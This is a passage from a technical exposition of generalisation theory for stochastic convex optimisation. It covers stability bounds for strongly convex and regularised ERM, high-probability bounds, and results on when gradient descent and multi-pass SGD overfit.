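Suppose every loss is λ-strongly convex and L-Lipschitz. Let ŵ minimise F_S, let v̂ minimise the empirical risk F_S⁽ⁱ⁾ of the changed sample, and let Δ = ‖v̂ − ŵ‖. The proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues bounds F_S(v̂) − F_S(ŵ) above and below.

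**From below.** A strongly convex function rises at least quadratically away from its minimiser, so

F_S(v̂) − F_S(ŵ) ≥ (λ/2)Δ².

**From above.** The two empirical risks differ only in one example, which has weight 1/n. Therefore

F_S(v̂) − F_S(ŵ) = [F_S⁽ⁱ⁾(v̂) − F_S⁽ⁱ⁾(ŵ)] + (1/n)·[f(v̂, zᵢ) − f(ŵ, zᵢ)] + (1/n)·[f(ŵ, zᵢ′) − f(v̂, zᵢ′)].

The first bracket is at most zero, because v̂ minimises F_S⁽ⁱ⁾. The Lipschitz condition limits each of the other two brackets to LΔ, so the total is at most 2LΔ/n.

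**Combining the two.** From (λ/2)Δ² ≤ 2LΔ/n we get

Δ ≤ 4L/(λn).

The Lipschitz condition then limits the change in any loss to LΔ, so the ERM is uniformly stable with γ = 4L²/(λn). By the previous subsection, its expected excess risk is also at most 4L²/(λn). Markov's inequality then gives the bound 4L²/(δλn) used earlier for the strongly convex example.

With L = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, replacing one example moves the ERM by at most 0.004. Without strong convexity, a single new mask can reveal the coordinate that an ERM had chosen. The ERM then moves to another basis vector, a distance of √2, however large the sample is.

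The constant 4 can be reduced to 2. F_S⁽ⁱ⁾ is also strongly convex, so the first bracket is at most −(λ/2)Δ², which halves the bound to 2L/(λn). The one-dimensional loss f(w, z) = −Lzw + (λ/2)w² with z = ±1 attains this bound. The minimiser of F_S is L/λ times the average sign, as long as this lies in the allowed set, and flipping one sign moves it by exactly 2L/(λn).

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the linear part alone, because the quadratic is the same for every example and cancels between the last two brackets of the proof. Only the part of the loss that varies between examples can move the minimiser.

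### Adding strong convexity to any convex loss

Now let the losses be convex and L-Lipschitz on a ball of radius B, with no strong convexity. Define ŵ_λ as the minimiser of

F_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Optimisation researchers and statisticians call this regularised ERM. The penalty makes the objective λ-strongly convex, and since it is the same for every example, ŵ_λ moves by at most 4L/(λn) when one example changes. The original loss f therefore changes by at most 4L²/(λn), and the replace-one identity gives

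E F(ŵ_λ) ≤ E F_S(ŵ_λ) + 4L²/(λn).

Adding the penalty at ŵ_λ can only increase the right-hand side. Since ŵ_λ minimises the penalised empirical risk, we can then put w⋆ in its place:

E F(ŵ_λ) ≤ E[F_S(w⋆) + (λ/2)‖w⋆‖²] + 4L²/(λn) ≤ F(w⋆) + (λ/2)B² + 4L²/(λn).

A larger λ makes the output more stable but allows the penalty to shift it further from the optimum. The two error terms are equal at λ = √8·L/(B√n), which gives

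E F(ŵ_λ) − F(w⋆) ≤ √8·LB/√n ≈ 2.83·LB/√n.

The proof does not use the dimension, so the bound also holds in infinite dimensions. The table shows the two terms for L = B = 1 and n = 10,000.

| λ | Error from the penalty, λ/2 | Error from instability, 4/(λn) | Bound on expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.4 | 0.4005 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
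| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.5004 |

To get a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, we apply Markov's inequality to the excess risk of the penalised problem, which is never negative. This divides the instability term by δ and leaves the penalty term unchanged. With a new choice of λ, the bound becomes √8·LB/√(δn). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state a larger bound, (4LB/√(δn))·(1 + 8/(δn)), because they use the Lipschitz constant of the whole penalised loss.

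### Why a penalty differs from a norm constraint

In infinite dimensions, uniform convergence fails for the masked norm on a ball of any radius. A quadratic penalty therefore can't be explained there as a convenient substitute for a limit on the norm of w, which is how textbooks often present it. That explanation works for support vector machines, for example, because a bound on the norm gives uniform convergence and the penalty is a way of enforcing the bound.

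Yet a single small λ gives exactly the right answer for two masked-norm problems with opposite solutions. In the first, the masks are still fair coins and x is always 0. The origin has zero empirical risk and zero penalty, while every other parameter has a positive penalty, so ŵ_λ = 0 for every λ > 0.

Now suppose that x is always e₁. Making any coordinate other than the first non-zero would increase the penalty without reducing the loss, so ŵ_λ has the form t·e₁. If q is the fraction of examples in which the first coordinate is present, the penalised empirical risk at t·e₁ is

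q(1 − t) + (λ/2)t².

Its slope in t is λt − q, which is negative for all t below 1 when λ ≤ q. The minimum is then at t = 1, so ŵ_λ = e₁, the exact optimum. With λ = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this fails only if the first coordinate is present in fewer than ten examples, and we expect it to be present in about 500.

No fixed radius does this, because the earlier calculation implies that, for any radius, ERM can have an excess risk of at least 1/4 in one of the two problems.

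For any single sample, ŵ_λ is the unique ERM on the ball of radius ‖ŵ_λ‖, so the penalty is still equivalent to a constraint in this sense. But that radius is 0 in the first problem and 1 in the second. The same fixed λ gives the right radius in both because the solution depends on how the penalty compares with the slope of the empirical risk. In an unseen direction the slope is zero, so any penalty keeps that coordinate at 0. In the direction of e₁ the slope is about 1/2, which is steeper than a small penalty all the way to the boundary, so the minimiser lies on the boundary.

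The penalty also repairs the version of the problem with a unique bad minimiser, in which a term 0.01·2⁻ʲ(wⱼ − 1)² pulls each coordinate towards 1. With the penalty, an unseen coordinate j settles at

0.02·2⁻ʲ / (0.02·2⁻ʲ + λ).

For j = 20 and λ = 0.01, this is about two millionths.

### Bounds that hold with high probability

The factor 1/√δ becomes large when we need many guarantees at once. Suppose we train with 1,000 settings and want all the bounds to hold together with probability 0.99. A union bound requires δ = 10⁻⁵ for each setting. Then 1/√δ is 316, whereas √ln(1/δ), the factor in Hoeffding's inequality, is only 3.4. For algorithms that are not ERMs, even Markov's inequality does not apply, because their gap can be negative.

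A different algorithm can avoid the problem by computing a penalised ERM on each of about log(1/δ) parts of the sample and using held-out examples to choose one of the resulting minimisers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention general methods of this kind, but in 2009 they asked whether the penalised ERM itself has a logarithmic dependence on 1/δ.

From here on, let losses lie between 0 and 1, and write G(S) for the generalisation gap F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S)) of a γ-stable algorithm. Replacing one example changes F(A(S)) by at most γ. It changes F_S(A(S)) by at most γ + 1/n, where the 1/n comes from the loss on the replaced example. So G changes by at most 2γ + 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's to any function of independent variables with limited changes of this kind, and it gives

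G(S) ≤ γ + (2γ + 1/n)·√(n·ln(1/δ)/2)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved a bound of this type in 2002. It works well when γ is of order 1/n. But the best penalty for a general convex loss makes γ of order 1/√n. At γ = 1/√n the bound exceeds √(2·ln(1/δ)), which is above 1 for every δ below 0.6. It is then vacuous at every sample size, although the expected gap is at most 1/√n.

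McDiarmid's inequality gives such a loose bound because it does not use the fact that G is an average over examples. Feldman and Vondrak first improved the bound in 2018, reducing the stability term from order γ√n to order √γ. The square root can be explained by a short argument from their later work. If we divide the sample into blocks of n′ examples, G is the average of the gaps on the blocks. For one block, with all other examples fixed, McDiarmid's inequality gives a gap of order γ√n′ + 1/√n′. This is smallest when n′ = 1/γ, which gives a gap of order √γ.

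The original proof used differential privacy, a theory of computations that reveal little about any one person's data. The proof considers m independent samples and a procedure that picks one with nearly the largest gap but depends only weakly on each example. Because this choice is stable, the chosen sample still has a small expected gap. The largest of the m gaps is therefore small on average, so a large gap must be rare in a single sample. The same paper proves that E[G²] ≤ 16γ² + 2/n, which has the right order in both γ and n.

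A year later, *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019) reduced the stability term to order γ·log n·log(n/δ) by using successively smaller datasets over about log n rounds. Penalised ERM with λ = log n/√n therefore has excess risk of order log(n/δ)/√n with probability at least 1 − δ. This settled the 2009 question for penalised ERM up to logarithmic factors.

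### Where the factor log n came from

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) removed one of the logarithms with a shorter proof in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. They bound the p-th moment norm ‖X‖ₚ = (E|X|ᵖ)^(1/p) of the gap X. By Markov's inequality, |X| exceeds e·‖X‖ₚ with probability at most e⁻ᵖ, so setting p = ln(1/δ) gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

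Let gᵢ be the difference F(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ), averaged over the replacement zᵢ′. Stability implies that n·G(S) differs from the sum of the gᵢ by at most 2γn. Each gᵢ has mean zero over zᵢ when the other examples are fixed, because zᵢ does not influence A(S⁽ⁱ⁾). If gᵢ depended on zᵢ alone, the terms would be independent and their sum would have a norm of order √(pn). But gᵢ also depends on the other examples, and changing any one of them can change gᵢ by up to 2γ.

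Bousquet and colleagues average out this dependence in stages, using blocks of 1, 2, 4, … examples. At the stage with block size m, they average each gᵢ over m other examples:

- By McDiarmid's inequality, this changes gᵢ by order γ√(pm).
- Given the examples outside a block, the m changes within it are independent with mean zero. Their sum is therefore larger than a single change by a factor of only √(pm), which makes it of order γpm.
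- There are n/m blocks, so the whole stage contributes order γpn.

The contribution does not depend on m, and there are log₂ n stages, so the total is of order γpn·log n. Dividing by n gives a stability term of order γ·log n·log(1/δ).

Whether the remaining log n was necessary stayed open until August 2026, when Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that

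‖G‖ₚ ≤ 33pγ + √(2p/n) for every p ≥ 2.

The proof first treats the case where every example is a random sign, and bounds an exponential moment of the sum in one step instead of in stages. The main quantity in that step equals the expected number of fixed points of a random map on sign vectors, and this number stays below a constant that does not depend on n. To extend the bound to general distributions, the proof pairs each example with an independent copy and uses random signs to choose between the two.

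The table shows what each stability term implies for penalised ERM on the unit ball with L = 1. We obtain the third column by setting γ = 4/(λn) and choosing the best λ for fixed δ.

| Bound | Stability term in the generalisation gap | Excess risk of penalised ERM | At n = 10⁶, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ√(n·log(1/δ)) | n^(−1/4) | 0.032 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | √(γ·log(1/δ)) | n^(−1/3) | 0.010 |
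| Feldman and Vondrak, 2019 | γ·log n·log(n/δ) | log n/√n | 0.014 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | γ·log n·log(1/δ) | √(log n/n) | 0.0037 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | γ·log(1/δ) | 1/√n | 0.001 |

The constants are large enough to matter. For γ = 1/√n and δ = 0.001, the explicit version of the newest bound is about 811/√n, which is vacuous until n reaches about 660,000. Chebyshev's inequality, applied to the second-moment bound from 2018, gives 134/√n for the same δ. The newer bound is better only for very small failure probabilities, such as δ = 10⁻⁶, where it gives about 1,434/√n and Chebyshev's inequality gives 4,243/√n.

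### Why the remaining term is necessary

Uniform stability alone cannot give a better order. Liu and Lu had shown in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) that a gap of order γ + 1/√n can occur with constant probability. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, extends this to small probabilities. For large n and any γ between 0 and 1, he constructs a γ-stable algorithm whose gap is at least of order

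min{1, γp + √(p/n)}

with probability at least e⁻ᵖ, for all p from 1 up to a constant times n. Setting p = ln(1/δ) shows that the term γ·log(1/δ) is unavoidable.

A simpler construction almost works, but its predictions can exceed the allowed range of the loss. Let each example contain a random sign, let T be the sum of the n signs, and let the algorithm make a prediction of size γT. Its gap is γT²/n, which reaches order γp with probability about e⁻ᵖ. The prediction then has size γ√(np), which exceeds the allowed range exactly when γp is larger than √(p/n). Cutting the prediction off at the limit would remove the part of the gap needed for the proof.

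Dewasurendra instead gives each example a random sign for each of exponentially many features. By chance, the signs of one feature may sum to n/4 or more over the sample. The algorithm responds only to such a feature, and limits its response to order γp to keep the loss in range. Since the feature's signs agree with each other on a constant fraction of the sample, the gap is also of order γp.

This learner is artificial, and Dewasurendra notes that structure such as convexity may give smaller gaps. The lower bound applies to any analysis that computes γ for an algorithm and then uses only γ and the range of the loss.

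### Strongly convex losses: excess risk below 1/√n

Even an algorithm that ignores its data has a generalisation gap of order 1/√n, because its empirical risk is an average of n random losses. Excess risk can be smaller. For fixed λ, a strongly convex ERM has expected excess risk at most 4L²/(λn), but a bound on the gap alone cannot give a high-probability guarantee at this rate.

The solution is to study the difference f(ŵ, z) − f(w⋆, z) instead of the loss itself. Write ε for the excess risk of ŵ. Strong convexity places ŵ within √(2ε/λ) of w⋆, so the difference has size at most L√(2ε/λ) on every example. Its average over n examples then fluctuates by about L√(2ε/(λn)). If ε is no larger than this fluctuation, solving for ε gives

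ε ≤ 2L²/(λn).

As ŵ approaches w⋆, the sampling noise in the comparison shrinks too. This calculation treats ŵ as if it did not depend on the sample, and a full proof uses stability to control that dependence. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy combined the two ideas in 2021 and obtained excess risk of order L²·log n·log(1/δ)/(λn). In November 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, removed the log n, so that with probability at least 1 − δ

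F(ŵ) − F(w⋆) ≤ C·L²·log(1/δ)/(λn)

for a constant C that does not depend on the dimension or the distribution. This answers the 2009 question for strongly convex losses, without any assumption that they are smooth. For L = 1, λ = 0.1, n = 10⁶ and δ = 10⁻⁶, the original bound of 4L²/(δλn) equals 40, which is useless, while the new one is about 0.00014 times C.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also cover approximate ERMs. An optimisation error of a adds the term L√(2a/λ) to the bound, and this term is not multiplied by log(1/δ).

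## Gradient methods: which ones avoid the dependence on dimension

The stability guarantee for penalised ERM assumes that we can compute the minimiser almost exactly. In practice, people usually run a gradient method for a limited number of steps and keep the parameter it reaches. Of the two simplest gradient methods, stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once has excess risk of order 1/√n in every dimension. The other, gradient descent on the whole sample, can do as badly as the worst ERM in high dimensions when it uses the step size that minimises the empirical risk fastest.

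### The two algorithms

Both methods start at w₁ = 0 and repeat the update

wₜ₊₁ = Π(wₜ − η·gₜ)

for T steps. Here η is the step size, gₜ is a subgradient, and Π moves any point outside the unit ball to the nearest point of the ball.

In full-batch gradient descent (GD), gₜ is a subgradient of the empirical risk F_S at wₜ, so every step uses all n examples. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), gₜ is a subgradient of the loss on a single example. One-pass SGD uses each example once, so T = n. Unless stated otherwise, both methods output the average w̄ of w₁, …, w_T.

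### Why one pass of SGD succeeds

The proof starts with an inequality that holds for any sequence of examples, random or not. Let u be any point of the ball. Projecting onto the ball cannot increase the distance to u, and gₜ has length at most 1, so

‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − u‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, wₜ − u⟩ + η².

By convexity, f(wₜ, zₜ) − f(u, zₜ) is at most ⟨gₜ, wₜ − u⟩. Rearranging gives

f(wₜ, zₜ) − f(u, zₜ) ≤ [‖wₜ − u‖² − ‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖²]/(2η) + η/2.

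When we add these inequalities over t = 1, …, n, the squared distances cancel except for the first and the last. The first is at most 1 because w₁ = 0, so

(1/n) · Σₜ [f(wₜ, zₜ) − f(u, zₜ)] ≤ 1/(2ηn) + η/2.

The left-hand side is the average regret, which is how much more the algorithm loses per example, as the examples arrive, than it would have lost by using u throughout. With η = 1/√n, the average regret is at most 1/√n. Zinkevich proved a bound of this type in 2003 that holds even if an adversary chooses the examples.

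Randomness matters only in the next step. SGD computes wₜ from z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, before it has used zₜ. The example zₜ is therefore fresh, and the expected value of f(wₜ, zₜ) equals that of F(wₜ). Taking u = w⋆ and using the convexity of F, we get

E F(w̄) − F(w⋆) ≤ (1/n) · Σₜ E[F(wₜ) − F(w⋆)] ≤ 1/√n.

This bounds the expected excess risk and does not depend on d. For n = 10,000, the bound is 0.01, compared with 0.028 for penalised ERM. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used this conversion from regret to excess risk to show that the masked-norm problem is learnable.

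A high-probability version needs only one more tool. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) applies Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to sums whose terms have mean zero given all the earlier ones. The terms here are the differences between F(wₜ) − F(w⋆) and f(wₜ, zₜ) − f(w⋆, zₜ), and each lies in an interval of length at most 4. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is therefore at most

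(1 + √(8·ln(1/δ)))/√n,

which is 0.084 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001.

The proof never mentions the empirical risk of w̄, and it does not use stability. But it uses each example only once. On a second pass, wₜ already depends on zₜ, so f(wₜ, zₜ) no longer estimates F(wₜ). The regret inequality still holds, but it then bounds only the empirical risk. The same calculation with F_S in place of f(·, zₜ) shows that GD satisfies

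F_S(w̄) ≤ min F_S + 1/(2ηT) + η/2.

To bound the excess risk of GD or of SGD with several passes, we need a separate bound on the generalisation gap.

### Smooth losses keep gradient methods stable

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) derives such a bound from uniform stability, which means that replacing one training example barely changes the output's loss on any example. The paper assumes that every loss is β-smooth, meaning that moving the parameter by a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr.

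For a convex β-smooth function and a step size of at most 2/β, a gradient step never increases the distance between two points. To see why, expand the squared distance between the points w and v after the step. It equals

‖w − v‖² − 2η⟨a, w − v⟩ + η²‖a‖²,

where a is the difference between the two gradients. A standard property of convex β-smooth functions is that ⟨a, w − v⟩ ≥ ‖a‖²/β. The last two terms therefore add up to at most zero when η ≤ 2/β.

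We can compare SGD's runs on two samples that differ in one example by drawing the same random position from both samples at each step. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs use the same example and the distance between their iterates does not grow. Otherwise, it grows by at most 2η. After T steps, the expected distance is at most 2ηT/n. For 1-Lipschitz losses, this also bounds the stability, averaged over the algorithm's random draws, and hence the expected generalisation gap.

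Adding the optimisation error gives an expected excess risk of at most

2ηT/n + 1/(2ηT) + η/2.

The first two terms add up to 2/√n when ηT = √n/2. A method can therefore make many passes over the data if it reduces the step size in proportion. For example, ten passes with η = 1/(20√n) are as good as one pass with η = 1/(2√n). Hardt and colleagues show that if the losses are also λ-strongly convex, SGD with a constant step size of at most 1/β has stability 2L²/(λn) after any number of steps, where L is the Lipschitz constant.

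### Without smoothness, instability grows with √T

When the loss has a kink, a gradient step can move two nearby points further apart. For the absolute value |w|, a step of size 0.1 moves the point 0.01 to −0.09 and the point −0.01 to 0.09. The distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18, although both steps use the same function.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how fast such errors can accumulate. Let δₜ be the distance at step t between two runs of GD on samples that differ in one example. The new squared distance is the old one plus two corrections. The first is η² times the squared length of the difference between the two subgradients, which is at most 4η². The second is −2η times the inner product of that difference with the difference in position. If both runs used the same function, convexity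 would make this inner product non-negative, and the second correction would only help. The two empirical risks have subgradients that differ by at most 2/n at any point, so

δₜ₊₁² ≤ δₜ² + 4η² + (4η/n)·δₜ.

Let D be the largest distance over the whole run. Adding up the inequalities gives D² ≤ 4η²T + (4ηT/n)·D, which implies

D ≤ 2η√T + 4ηT/n.

The second term is of the same order as for smooth losses. The first is new and does not shrink as n grows. It comes from the kinks, which can add 4η² to the squared distance at every step, even when the step does not use the changed example. Bassily and colleagues prove bounds of the same order for SGD with several passes.

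For GD, the expected excess risk is therefore at most

2η√T + 4ηT/n + 1/(2ηT) + η/2.

The usual step size for minimising F_S, η = 1/√T, makes the bound vacuous, because the first term is then 2 for every T and the excess risk of a 1-Lipschitz loss on the unit ball never exceeds 2. With η = n^(−3/2) and T = n², the first three terms are 2/√n, 4/√n and 1/(2√n), and GD matches the order of one-pass SGD in every dimension. The table shows the bound for n = 10,000.

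| Step size η | Steps T | 2η√T | 4ηT/n | Optimisation error | Bound on expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁴ | 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 2.05 (vacuous) |
| 0.0005 | 10⁴ | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.065 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10¹⁰ | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.0005 | 0.42 |

No other step size avoids the need for n² steps. The product of η√T and 1/(ηT) is 1/√T, so at least one of them is T^(−1/4) or more, and T^(−1/4) is larger than 1/√n until T reaches n². In the third row, GD takes 100 million steps and computes 10,000 subgradients at each, a trillion in all, while one-pass SGD computes only 10,000 in total and has the better guarantee.

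### Instability alone does not cause overfitting

The stability bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Bassily and colleagues show this with the loss max(0, w₁, …, w_d), where w₁, …, w_d now denote the coordinates of w. If every example has this loss, 0 is a valid subgradient at the origin, so GD can stay there. Suppose one example is replaced by a linear loss with a tiny slope that pushes all the coordinates slightly above zero. Each later step then lowers a different coordinate by about η. After T steps, T coordinates are near −η, and the parameter is about η√T from the origin.

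Changing one training example in this way moves GD's output a long way but barely affects its population risk, which is nearly the same at every point GD can reach. SGD is also unstable on this problem, yet its excess risk is small. GD can overfit only when a problem combines instability with a failure of uniform convergence, so that the unstable steps lead to a parameter whose empirical risk is misleadingly low.

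Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, built the first such problem by combining the max loss with random masks like those of the 2009 example. In outline, each step of GD moves one more unseen coordinate by about η. After T steps the parameter has length about η√T but still adds little to the loss on the sample. A fresh mask reveals about half of its coordinates, so the excess risk is of order η√T. The construction needs about T unseen coordinates, and each coordinate is unseen with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the dimension must be exponential in n. For n = T = 20 it is above 670 million.

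GD still needs n² steps when a quadratic penalty is added. Amir and colleagues consider GD on the penalised empirical risk, with step sizes 2/(λ(t + 1)) and an average that gives later iterates more weight. The excess risk can be of order 1/(λ√T) + λ. With λ = 1/√n, this is a constant after n steps and falls to order 1/√n only after n² steps. The exact penalised minimiser has low excess risk, but n steps do not bring GD close enough to it.

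### Bringing the dimension down to order n

Feldman's packing vectors are the natural way to reduce the dimension, but they are only roughly perpendicular. A step towards one vector therefore also changes the iterate's inner products with the others, so later steps can undo earlier ones.

*The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* avoids this interference by placing many copies of Feldman's problem in perpendicular subspaces. GD takes one step in each copy, and together these steps lead to a bad approximate ERM. Since the number of copies grows with T and each copy has dimension proportional to n, the total dimension is of order nT, or n² when T = n. The losses are differentiable, so the result does not depend on which subgradient the algorithm receives at a kink. However, they are not smooth enough for the bound of Hardt and colleagues to apply.

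Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced the dimension to order n + T^(1/3). A single copy of Feldman's problem is enough if GD can keep moving towards the same bad vector for T steps. The original max loss allows only about d such steps, one for each coordinate. Livni added terms that compare pairs of coordinates, so that GD can pass an increase of η from one coordinate to the next and then start another behind it. The coordinates gradually form a staircase with heights η, 2η, 3η and so on, up to order dη. Building it takes order d³ steps, so when T is of that order, the staircase's length of order η·d^(3/2) is again of order η√T.

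The table gives the exact conditions. In each case the loss may depend on η, T and n.

| Source | Dimension | Other conditions | Lower bound on excess risk, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and colleagues | At least T·2^(n+5) + 20η²T² | None on η, T or n | min{η√T + 1/(ηT), 1}, in expectation |
| *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* | 178nT + 2n² + max{1, 25η²T²} | T > 3200² and η ≤ 1/(5√T) | min{η√T + 1/(ηT), 1}, with probability at least 1/6 |
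| Livni | d + 1, for any d ≥ 4096 | T ≥ 10, any η > 0 and any n | min{d/(1032n), 1} · min{η√(min{d³/136, T}), 1}, with probability 1/2 |

Livni's bound also covers dimensions below n. With η of order 1/√T and T at most of order n^(3/2), GD can have excess risk of order d/n + 1/√n. This matches, up to a logarithmic factor, the upper bound that Carmon and colleagues proved for every ERM. Feldman had already shown that some ERM can have excess risk this large, but not that GD with its usual step size can. Livni leaves open whether a smaller step size helps when d is below n, for example by reducing the excess risk to order dη√T/n + 1/√n.

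The constants in these theorems are so small that the bounds are of little use for samples of realistic size. Livni's lower bound has a leading factor of 1/139,264 and uses losses with Lipschitz constant 4. When the losses are rescaled to Lipschitz constant 1, the guaranteed excess risk is at most about two millionths. The 1/√n upper bound for one-pass SGD falls below that only when n exceeds 300 billion. The theorems still show that no dimension-independent bound can hold for GD with these settings, however large the sample.

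### Training for more than n² steps

A very small step size makes η√T negligible, but the term ηT/n still grows with T. For smooth losses, ηT/n is the only stability term. It has been harder to settle whether this term reflects real overfitting.

Without the projection onto the ball, a one-dimensional example is enough. Let f(w, z) = zw, where z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let z̄ be the average sign in the sample. After T steps GD reaches w = −ηT·z̄. The population risk is zero everywhere, and the empirical risk at this point is −ηT·z̄², so the expected generalisation gap is exactly ηT/n. But this gap reaches 1 only when ηT = n, and w then has size about √n, so the losses are very large. With the projection, the gap in this example cannot exceed |z̄|, which is about 1/√n.

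Stopping early is therefore enough for linear losses, even without a projection. Amir, Livni and Srebro (2022), in *Thinking Outside the Ball*, prove the same for generalised linear losses, which depend on w through one inner product. Up to logarithmic factors, GD without projection or penalty needs 1/ε² examples and 1/ε² steps to reach a loss within ε of the best in the unit ball. Their proof uses uniform convergence over a ball that depends on the distribution, instead of stability. The lower bounds for GD do not apply to these losses.

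For general convex losses with the projection, Burla and Livni proved the first lower bound that grows polynomially with training time. They follow GD on a version of their problem in which every near-minimiser of the empirical risk is bad, and calculate how far it has moved towards the bad codeword after T steps. For d = 6n, any η between 0 and 1 and ηT > √n, the excess risk is at least of order

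min{ √(ηT/n^(3/2)), 1 }

with probability at least 1/2. Before this, only exponentially long training was known to cause overfitting when η√T is small.

The table compares this with the upper bound for n = 10,000, ignoring constants and assuming η is small enough that η√T is negligible.

| ηT | Lower bound, √(ηT/n^(3/2)) | Upper bound, ηT/n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
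| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | Vacuous |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | Vacuous |

The first row is the successful choice η = n^(−3/2) and T = n², where the bounds agree. If we train a hundred times longer with the same step size, the worst-case excess risk could be anywhere between 0.1 and a constant near 1. Burla and Livni leave this gap open, and as of December 2026 no later result appears to have closed it. Their lower bound does not cover smooth losses.

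### A second pass can undo the guarantee

SGD normally makes several passes in practice, and the regret argument covers only the first. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, determined what can happen afterwards. From the end of the second pass onward, the worst-case excess risk is of order

η√T + 1/(ηT),

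capped at a constant, for up to n passes. With η = 1/√n, one pass guarantees excess risk of order 1/√n, but after two passes it can be a constant.

The lower bound holds with probability 1/2 for every n ≥ 24, in dimension 512n + 1, and for any order of the examples within each pass. The upper bound follows from stability, and its extra term ηT/n is at most η√T when T ≤ n².

The hard problem uses Feldman's random sets V of packing vectors. During the first pass, the main part of the parameter stays at the origin, while tiny changes in some extra coordinates record the examples. By the end of the pass, these coordinates describe the whole sample, so the subgradients can then point towards a packing vector that belongs to none of the sampled sets. That vector has the lowest possible loss on every example in the sample, so no later example pushes the parameter back. The subgradients cannot pick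 out such a vector during the first pass, because it would have to be absent from examples that SGD has not yet seen.

A smaller step size helps only partly. After K passes, the best choice of η gives a worst-case excess risk of order (Kn)^(−1/4). For n = 10,000, ignoring constants, this is 0.08 after two passes and 0.03 after a hundred. It takes 10,000 passes to return to 0.01, the value after a single pass. A second pass can do much less harm when the losses are smooth. With η = 1/√n, the expected generalisation gap after two passes is then at most 4/√n.

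As with GD, the constants are tiny. For 34 or more passes, the proof guarantees an excess risk of only about 0.00004 when η√T is at least 1. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open how quickly the excess risk can rise during the second pass, and whether several passes can be harmful for problems in which uniform convergence holds.

### Low population risk with a poor fit to the sample

Koren and colleagues gave an example in which one-pass SGD reaches low population risk while its empirical risk stays high, an effect they call benign underfitting. Their example needs a dimension of at least 2^(4n·log n). *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* reduced the required dimension to order n², and Vansover-Hager and colleagues reduced it further to order n·log n.

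The last of these constructions reverses the roles of the sample and the population. Each packing vector now belongs to the random set V with probability of order 1/n², so a fresh example almost never penalises it. But there are so many packing vectors that one is likely to belong to all of the first n/16 sets and none of the later ones. SGD stays near the origin while it processes the first n/16 examples, then moves towards this vector, which the remaining examples do not penalise. Its output therefore has a high loss on one sixteenth of the sample and a low loss on almost every new example.

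In the decomposition of excess risk into three differences, the generalisation gap is then large and negative, the optimisation error is large and positive, and they nearly cancel. Bounding the two separately therefore cannot explain why SGD succeeds here. Stability cannot explain it either, because the average effect of replacing one example equals the expected generalisation gap. That effect is therefore also a constant, so one-pass SGD is unstable even in the weakest sense.

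The opposite combination, low population risk with a much lower empirical risk, is impossible in stochastic convex optimisation. The regret inequality holds for every u in the ball, including one chosen after seeing the sample, so we can take u to be an ERM. The expected average loss of SGD on the incoming examples is at least F(w⋆), and therefore

E[min F_S] ≥ F(w⋆) − 1/√n.

The expected minimum of the empirical risk is at most 1/√n below F(w⋆). For any algorithm, the expected generalisation gap is therefore at most the expected excess risk plus 1/√n. An algorithm whose empirical risk is far below its population risk must therefore have large excess risk.

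SGD no longer underfits if each of its n steps uses an example drawn at random, with replacement, from the whole sample. The draws are then independent, so the regret argument applies to F_S and brings the expected empirical risk within 1/√n of its minimum. Koren and colleagues prove that the population risk also converges at the optimal rate, for a suitable average of the iterates, even though some examples appear several times and about 37% never appear. By contrast, one pass over a shuffled sample can leave an optimisation error of order n^(−1/4) even with the best step size.

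Sampling with replacement generalises well for only a little longer than one pass. After order n·log n steps, the method has probably drawn every example at least once. Vansover-Hager and colleagues show that from then on it can overfit in the same way as SGD after its second pass.

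## When a stability argument is needed

A guarantee has to use properties of the algorithm only when the sample is too small for simpler arguments. With enough examples, uniform convergence holds over all parameters. The theorem of Carmon and colleagues applies to every ERM and requires fewer examples. When the sample is smaller still, some ERMs fail, and stability is one of several ways to show that a particular algorithm doesn't fail.

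### The answer by sample size

The table gives the answer for d = 1,000,000 and a target error of ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

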